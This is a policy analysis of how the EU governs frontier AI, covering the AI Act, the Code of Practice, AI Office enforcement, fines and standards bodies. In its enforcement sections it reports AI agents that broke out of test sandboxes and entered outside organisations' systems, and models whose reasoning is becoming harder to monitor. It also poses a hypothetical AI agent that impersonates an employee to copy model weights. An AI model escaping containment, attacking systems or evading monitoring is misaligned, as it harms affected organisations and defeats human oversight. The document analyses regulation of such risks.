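The case for publishing the first three is strong. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessment and published criteria for trusted partners. Independent experts with security clearances could examine the pass mark and the tasks and publish an opinion on whether the tests measure what they should and whether officials apply them equally. They would need protection from dismissal by the agency they review, or they would have the same weakness METR has with Anthropic.

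A partly secret standard may still leave companies dissatisfied. For years, the Federal Reserve published the economic scenarios for its stress tests of large banks but withheld the models it used to calculate losses, partly so that banks could not tailor their investments to the models. Banks complained that they could not predict how much capital they would need, and sued in 2024. In 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models.

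Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a public scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find them. Officials could use such a scale without revealing how a particular jailbreak works. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. Commerce would then have had to explain why it acted anyway. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that produces this result, so the government should get outside review before adopting the companies' draft.

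Commerce could also replace private letters with a published control. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing holding category for newly controlled items, once Commerce has identified the technical features that cause concern. The same limits would then apply to every developer, but Commerce would first have to decide how much of the threshold it could safely disclose.

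## The EU Code of Practice: how statutory duties are made specific

The European Union regulates frontier AI through the AI Act of 2024, whose duties for the most capable models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act states those duties in a few general lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can meet them. The European Commission has also published guidelines and reports on how to interpret both texts. Only the Act binds companies, but the Code, guidelines and reports contain most of the detail. All of them are public, unlike the White House's testing framework.

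### From Article 55 to a company's own risk tiers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. The duty to assess and mitigate is the most general. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and to large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

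The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, breaks this duty into commitments, each with more detailed "measures". Under Commitment 4, a company that has signed the Code must decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the main risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

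Amazon, which has signed the Code, promises in its framework to act when a model gives novices "material uplift", but does not define this with a number. A measurable tier might be reached when ten in a hundred novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with the model's help. If nine in a hundred succeed in a trial, the safety margin may require the company to treat the tier as reached. The company must then justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

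But the company still chooses ten instead of five or thirty, and decides what margin is "appropriate". GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that this discretion makes biological evaluations hard to compare, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The company doesn't need approval before releasing a model. It normally has to deliver its report by the time the model goes on the market, but can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

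### The legal force of each layer

| Layer | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | Binds every provider of a covered model |
| Delegated acts on which models the Act covers | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Binding |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | Voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
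| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on companies or courts, but the Commission needs a reason to depart from them |
| Reports and published answers | The AI Office or its parent department | Not binding, but they indicate how officials read the rules |

Article 55 lets a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only harmonised standards, which may later replace the Code, give a provider a presumption of conformity with the law. The Code's objectives, which Future of Life Institute also reproduces, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed the Code and still find that it had broken the Act.

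The Commission issued guidelines for model providers on 18 July 2025, and the law firm Jones Day (2025) advised companies to read the Code together with them. The guidelines deal mainly with who owes the duties. For example, a company that modifies another developer's model counts as a provider itself once the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company that uses 2.5 × 10²⁵ to modify it exceeds the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ and has to assess the systemic risks itself.

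Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, so a provider can argue that a guideline is wrong. But the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, that the Commission may not depart from its published guidelines without reasons compatible with equal treatment. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers to common questions about the Act, drawn from webinars and consultations.

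### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and researchers, civil society and others may support the work. The article does not set a voting rule.

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office, counts thirteen of these experts and more than a thousand participants who commented in workshops and in writing over eleven months. The experts produced three drafts and a final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

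The chairs decided what the code would say, with advice from the participants. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that they had refined the text after reviewing comments on the second draft and would "again draw on your feedback" for the last one. They could have kept a measure that hundreds of participants opposed, or dropped one because a few made a good case against it. A committee working by consensus in the ISO/IEC sense would have had to resolve any substantial objection before keeping a measure.

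The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, then assessed whether the Code adequately covered the duties in the Act and concluded that it did. The participants did not have to endorse it first. As adopted in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so companies could not have escaped the duties by obstructing the drafting.

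This procedure is faster than consensus and harder for one industry to block. Prović adds that standards bodies often allow little public input and charge fees that exclude smaller groups, but warns that inclusion can become performative. That risk is greater when drafters don't have to resolve objections, because participants may never learn whether their arguments made a difference. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found both "cautionary tales and best practice" in the process and called for a public report on it.

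### Objections and missing signatures

Some critics thought the drafters were taking decisions that belonged to legislators. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, cited case law that reserves the essential rules of a subject to the legislature. The third draft had required signatories to assess four risks and left others, such as harm to fundamental rights, largely optional, although the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The final Code partly addressed the criticism by requiring signatories to consider the wider types of risk too, but they decide which of these their models pose.

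In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, Bryson (2025) reported a suspicion that the process was a "Trojan Horse" in which amateurs with ties to industry bypassed the EU's legitimate procedures. Industry complained, among other things, that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act, which allows internal testing. The chairs kept the requirement but exempted models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Earlier drafts contained whistleblower protections. The final text refers to an existing EU directive, which Prović notes would probably not protect employees in the United States.

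The subtitle of another critique, *The AI Act's GPAI Code: Hidden Policy Choices*, describes the problem fairly. Deciding which risks every company must assess is a political choice even when experts make it. But the legislature left "systemic risk" broad and provided for a code to fill in the detail, so somebody had to make these choices. The chairs at least made them in drafts that anyone could read.

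The European Commission's regularly updated page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

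A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. The European Commission (2025), in its answers to questions about the Code, expects such a company to explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta can therefore reject the Code's measures, but it will probably have to explain each difference.

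### How the Code changes

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Between reviews, it may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. If it updates the text, it will share the new version with the signatories and invite them to sign. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

A company can therefore decline an update but cannot block it for the others. The European Commission's answers leave open whether a company that declines the new text could keep relying on the old one. That would presumably depend on whether the AI Office still considered the old text adequate. The chairs had recommended emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases, but this is hard to do if each company has to sign again.

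Guidance is quicker because nobody has to sign it. In the chapter's recitals, signatories agreed in advance to interpret the chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". The AI Office therefore has the same reason as US agencies to present a change as guidance.

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how evidence of models' behaviour in use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The taskforce lets companies raise an ambiguity before it affects a release, which OpenAI failed to do with the disputed sentence in its framework. But it also gives the companies regular opportunities to influence how their supervisor reads the rules, while the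 outside groups that commented on the drafts have no equivalent role in it.

Each signatory must also keep its own safety framework up to date. It must reassess the framework at least once a year, and the assessment must cover any instances in which the company failed to follow the framework. It must give the AI Office the changelog and an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office doesn't approve these updates.

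This lets the AI Office see more than the public can. Zhu found that companies' changelogs often omit material changes, but an official with both full versions can compare them line by line. The Code only requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only "as necessary".

### Which models the duties cover

The Commission can change which models Article 55 covers without amending the Code. It may adopt a delegated act to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for presuming systemic risk, or to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect, and the companies have no vote on it.

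The chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming it would apply to five to fifteen providers. In July 2025, Prović put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. Both figures could be right, since eleven providers with three models each would produce that total. However, the chairs expected hundreds of such models within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

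Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the presumption for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its provider would then have no Article 55 duties for that model unless the Commission designated the model individually, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Changing the threshold could affect more companies than any rewording of the Code's measures.

The direction of any change is also disputed. The chairs wanted the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study that the Commission's research centre published, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Biases in a popular model can do widespread harm even if the model is not especially capable. The definition of systemic risk mentions both high-impact capabilities and reach, so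 each side can cite it.

### The instruction to read for purpose

The recital that mentions guidance also requires signatories to interpret every commitment and measure in the chapter "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", citing the rapid pace of AI development as a reason.

The instruction could matter when a company keeps postponing a launch. A signatory must normally send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months, but may skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. Suppose a company expects to launch a new model in three weeks, skips the update, and then postpones the launch month after month. On a literal reading, it could claim the exception each time, provided it honestly expected to launch within a month. But the exception exists to spare companies a report that a newer one will soon replace,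 and here the AI Office would have no current assessment of a widely used model. A reading based on that purpose would require the company to send the update.

Companies can appeal to purpose as well. The recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A signatory could argue that a measure serves no purpose for a particular model, as Fuller might have argued about the truck on its plinth. But the objective in the recital is to assess and mitigate risk, so the company would need to show that it had dealt with the risk in another way.

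### Who inside a company is responsible for risk?

Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board or another independent body assurance that the risk management is adequate. A company must allocate these across its levels, from the board down to operational teams, "as suitable for" its structure.

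The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by its digital department on 28 October, covers how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the department thought most needed clarification, and applies the three usual methods of interpretation in EU law. Literal interpretation looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation at the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation at the provision's purpose. The report also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

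The methods can give different answers to the same question. For example, a hypothetical large signatory might have a head of research who also monitors the risks from its models.

The wording allows this arrangement. The Code presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research or product development. A company that does not meet all the conditions may still try to show that its own allocation of responsibilities is clear and suitable.

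The context weakens the company's case, because it suggests that a large AI company needs a good reason to combine the two jobs. The same list relaxes the separation for small and medium-sized firms, which suggests that the drafters regarded it as normal for large ones. Under Measure 8.3, sufficient independence for the staff who assess risk is a sign of a healthy risk culture. EU banking law is also relevant if it counts as related law. It requires a bank's head of risk management to be an independent senior manager, unless the bank's size and activities do not justify a separate post.

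The arrangement is even harder to defend given the purpose of monitoring, which is to catch what the people building a model overlook or play down. A head of research whose project depends on the release is badly placed to do that. If one person could do both jobs without any further check, dividing the responsibilities would have little practical effect. Proportionality limits this argument, because there might be remedies other than appointing a separate executive, such as giving the monitoring to a team that reports directly to a board committee.

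Because the Code tells signatories to interpret it according to its purpose, the best reading is probably that a large company may combine the jobs only if it adds an equally independent check. The company could object that this turns an optional condition into a duty, which would amend the Code without anyone's agreement. Allowing other kinds of check avoids most of that problem.

The methods diverge less on whether a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can oversee risk in place of a board committee. The measure allows "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)", and the Trust's members may not directly hold company stock. The Trust is told of the company's decisions on individual models only after they are made, but the measure requires oversight of processes, not approval of each release. Under a purposive reading, the body must also have enough information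 and influence to correct a bad process, so a trust that only received reports would not be "suitable".

### The status of the Commitment 8 report

The EU Publications Office's catalogue names the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which contains the AI Office, as the report's corporate author and lists no individual authors. Nothing in the AI Act makes such a report binding, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it, and a court may disagree with it.

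It is less clear whether the report counts as the "AI Office guidance" that signatories have agreed to follow when they interpret the chapter. The department published it under its own name, with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist, much as a regulator would issue guidance. But the report is framed as the answer to a "research question", and it interprets the Code, whereas the recital refers to guidance on the AI Act. A signatory could hardly reject the report's interpretation and still claim to follow the Code if the report is guidance, but would only have to weigh its arguments if it is a study.

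The AI Office was clearer about the status of a report it had published a week earlier, on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. It had presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the resulting report as the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. A similar statement would have settled much of the doubt about the Commitment 8 report.

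The checklist also elaborates on the text it interprets. The legal analysis explains words that signatories have already accepted, but recommendations based on practice in other safety-critical industries add detail to them. Companies will probably follow these recommendations although they are not binding, because the department that published them also supervises compliance. A company that disagrees cannot normally challenge a non-binding document in the EU's courts. It would have to wait for the Commission to take a binding decision against it, and then argue that the decision relied on a mistaken reading.

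## The EU AI Office: interpreting the rules by enforcing them

The AI Office explains the AI Act to all companies through its guidelines and reports. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models and impose fines, so the Office can now also enforce its interpretation against individual companies. The Office interprets the Act whenever it uses these powers, even if it publishes nothing. Its questions show what officials think a duty covers, and its reaction to the answers shows how much they think a company must do to meet it.

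For example, the Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models. In August the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model. A developer that had planned only for human thieves would learn that officials expect it to plan for AI ones too. Suppose it answers that nobody can copy the model without a second employee's approval. If officials drop the subject, the developer will probably treat that control as adequate. If they ask what happens when an AI agent impersonates the second employee, it will conclude that it has more to do. Either way, the developer has a more definite idea of what "adequate" means, without a court ruling.

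### From dialogue to fines

The Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an FAQ entry, describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials assess a company's practices and clarify what they expect. The Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient.

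| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss a company's practices and press for improvements | Involves no formal power |
| Information request | Demand documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance | Must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Usually follows when the information is insufficient or the scientific panel raises an alert |
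| Required measures | Make the company comply or reduce a risk | Needs a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market | Reserved for the most serious cases |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Needs an intentional or negligent breach, and the company must have a chance to respond |

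The Commission does not have to use these powers in order, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) let it use its other powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach. This is the nearest EU equivalent to the export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, although the EU has published the conditions for using this power.

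When the Commission evaluates a model, it may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because the company could otherwise learn the test tasks and train its next model on them.

At several points, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. Such a settlement can fix a problem quickly, but it does not establish whether the Act required the fix, so other companies learn only what that company was willing to offer.

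### How large a fine could be

For a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the highest possible fine is

max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million).

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million (3% of turnover). The fixed amount of €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the actual fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

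The 3% ceiling on fines for model providers in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* applies to all the punishable conduct it lists. That list, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, includes refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but the Act has no such tier for these providers.

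California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover and a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine would face an expected penalty of €60 million, enough to pay for a good deal of testing. A company also gains less in the EU by writing a vaguer safety framework, because Article 55 imposes its duties whatever the framework contains, while SB 53 mainly enforces what the company has promised.

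### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then.

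The wider group had to explain how it complies with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about their duties under Article 55. Its questions covered how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations implies that officials care whether a company acts on the results of outside testing, as well as whether the testing takes place.

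Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Informal cooperation can therefore spare a company a formal request. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then risks a fine for not answering. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires every request, including the first, to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

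The Office cannot yet enforce the rules for every model. Providers generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has put its most pointed questions to OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and to Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Office had formally demanded more by 9 October.

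*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report on further questions in late November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a new round of questions or a fuller account of October's.

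The question about monitoring goes beyond the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that it could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less reliably than before, but released the model anyway. No provision of the Act requires a model's reasoning to be readable. If the Commission decides that developers cannot mitigate risks they cannot observe, it will have added a fairly specific requirement to a general duty.

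The Commission had made no formal finding against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

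The Commission has to show that the Act covers these incidents before it can fine anyone over them. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of coverage in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed the answer. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

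OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they were testing models in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to attack real companies. On this reading, an exempt test remains exempt even if the model escapes.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing that happened during testing could breach the Act. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also not help a company testing a model it had already put on the market.

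The hacks that first drew the Commission's attention also happened before it gained the power to fine on 2 August. Although the companies' duties already applied, they could object that a fine for those events would be retroactive. The Commission's safest course would therefore be to examine what the companies did after the tests rather than the tests themselves. If a developer learned in July that its agents could break out of a sandbox, and in September was still selling a similar model on the basis of an old risk assessment, neither the exemption nor the date would be much of a defence.

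### What signing the Code is worth

Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show compliance, and the Commission has promised them increased trust, as Christoph notes. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, so signing could reduce it.

A non-signatory such as Meta has to give the Office more detail than a signatory does, because it must justify its own measures. For example, instead of providing the random samples that the Code requires from each evaluation, it might let officials search its complete test logs under supervision. This could be more informative, but the company would have to convince the Office that it was.

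Signing the Code has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from questions. It may give the Office more to ask about, because signatories have accepted detailed measures that officials can compare with their conduct. But the Commission would still have to show that a departure from the Code also breached the Act.

### Interpretations that outsiders never see

Confidential dialogue has advantages. A company will describe a security weakness more frankly if the description stays private, and officials can correct a misunderstanding in days. Publishing some of the answers would also be dangerous.

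But officials can settle what a rule means in private discussions with a developer. Suppose a developer asks whether it may review only one in twenty of the sessions in which its agents use outside systems, and officials say that this is enough for now. The developer designs its monitoring around that figure. A competitor that never asked reviews every session, and a third company hears from another official that one in ten is the minimum. Each company is following the AI Office's interpretation as it understands it. Researchers and customers see only the general duty to mitigate risk.

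Under EU law, a company may also be able to hold the Commission to such assurances if they were precise, unconditional, consistent with the law and given by the responsible officials. An informal remark will seldom be precise enough, but a written reply might be. A formal case would not reveal much more, because the procedural rules protect business secrets and let only the accused company see the Commission's file, and only after the preliminary findings.

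Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the problem starts earlier, because the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the providers partly define. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, and OpenAI counted each refusal as if the model had completed the task. This is cautious, but it is still a choice about which error to risk, even though it looks like a technical detail. Outsiders cannot contest such a choice unless they can see that someone made it. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where developers make these judgements, and that developers explain their position on each.

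The Office could similarly publish anonymised summaries of the positions it takes in dialogue with developers. This would be a small step, since it already answers common questions in public. It could say, for example, that reviewing one session in twenty was too little for agents with internet access, without naming the developer or describing its systems.

### Who can prompt or contest the Office

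Several bodies can influence the Office, but none can overrule it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) lists three that support enforcement.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has the most direct role. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a systemic risk, which may lead the Commission to evaluate the model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. The Commission "may" act in both cases but does not have to.

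The AI Board represents the member states and advises the Commission. The Commission informs the Board about fines, but the Board cannot veto them. The Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society. Uuk reports that the Forum held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, where it elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and the AI Office briefed it on enforcement.

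Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model). If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the provider comment before closing them. The procedural rules don't give this right to researchers or victims of a hack.

Providers have the strongest means of contesting a decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel them or change the amount. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages.

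A company that objects to a question is in a weaker position, because a simple request is probably not a decision it can challenge. If OpenAI believed the research exemption covered the Hugging Face incident, it could refuse to answer, wait for a binding decision and then sue, but it would risk a fine if it lost. The courts are also slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the Court of Justice confirmed only in 2024 that the fine could not stand. Until judges rule on the AI Act, companies will follow the Commission's reading.

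Outside groups can rarely sue over an interpretation they consider too lenient. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, they normally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which is hard when everyone shares the danger. Like US agencies, the regulator can expect most lawsuits to come from companies that want a narrower reading.

### Is enforcement too slow and too trusting?

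In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier AI. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. They also called on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

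The AI Office needs enough staff to carry out this verification. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was providing support. Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced and cites Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

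The Office can hire independent experts, but few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked with the developers. The procedural rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but it further reduces the number of experts the Office can hire.

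The Commission replies that dialogue often improves a company's practices sooner than a formal case would, and that it will go further where dialogue fails. Virkkunen said in October that the Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was ready to take all necessary steps. She also said in her parliamentary reply that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. In May, the Commission had depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI had offered access to a model, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO.

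The complaint about speed is only partly fair. The Office sent requests three weeks after it gained its powers, and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic further when it found their first documents insufficient. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but took two years to impose a fine. By that standard, four months without a finding is normal. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so if a decision took two years, the Commission would be interpreting the Act for models that had long since been replaced. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but had not announced any by early December.

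The complaint about trust is harder to answer, because an information request obtains only the company's own account, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers does little to deter them if nobody can check. The Commission could test whether an escape is still possible by evaluating a model directly, with the access its procedural rules allow. Even a few such evaluations would make other companies' answers more reliable, since no company would know whether its model would be evaluated next.

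## Technical standards committees in Europe and China: the consensus requirement

The Code of Practice fills in the details of the AI Act only until European technical standards are ready. A committee has to write those standards by consensus, so it must resolve sustained objections that the Code's drafters could overrule. The committee started before the drafters did and has completed one of the standards the Commission requested, but it finished too late for the duties that standard explains to start on time. China's main committee for AI security standards works under state direction, and its safety framework has gone through three versions in two years.

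### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026. A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through six stages:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular articles of the law. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025.
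2. **Drafting.** The work goes to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Those bodies appoint the experts, who agree the text in working groups. Commission officials attend but cannot vote.
3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies open the draft to comments, usually for twelve weeks, and each country votes on it. Anyone in a member country may comment.
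4. **Formal vote.** The committee revises the draft in response to the comments. The national bodies vote again, and larger countries' votes count for more.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
6. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard have legal effect.

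A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. For example, if a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on risk management, a regulator who thinks its risk management is poor has to prove it, whereas a firm that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act. Using the standard is voluntary, but it protects a company better than signing the Code of Practice, which gives no such presumption.

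The Commission's checklist for assessing a standard requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard should also avoid interpreting the law. This condition is hard to meet, because a standard on bias that specifies which groups' error rates to compare already interprets the Act.

The Commission accepts that it may not interfere in the technical content of the standards, but it has a lot of influence over it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" in that standard mainly means risk to an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it means risk of harm to people. So the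 experts in JTC 21 need to agree among themselves and also satisfy the Commission, which is an observer without a vote.

### High-risk systems come first

The Commission's requests cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, score exams, assess credit or control critical infrastructure. The duties apply to the company that provides the system. They affect a frontier model developer if it sells such a system itself, or if a customer builds one on its model.

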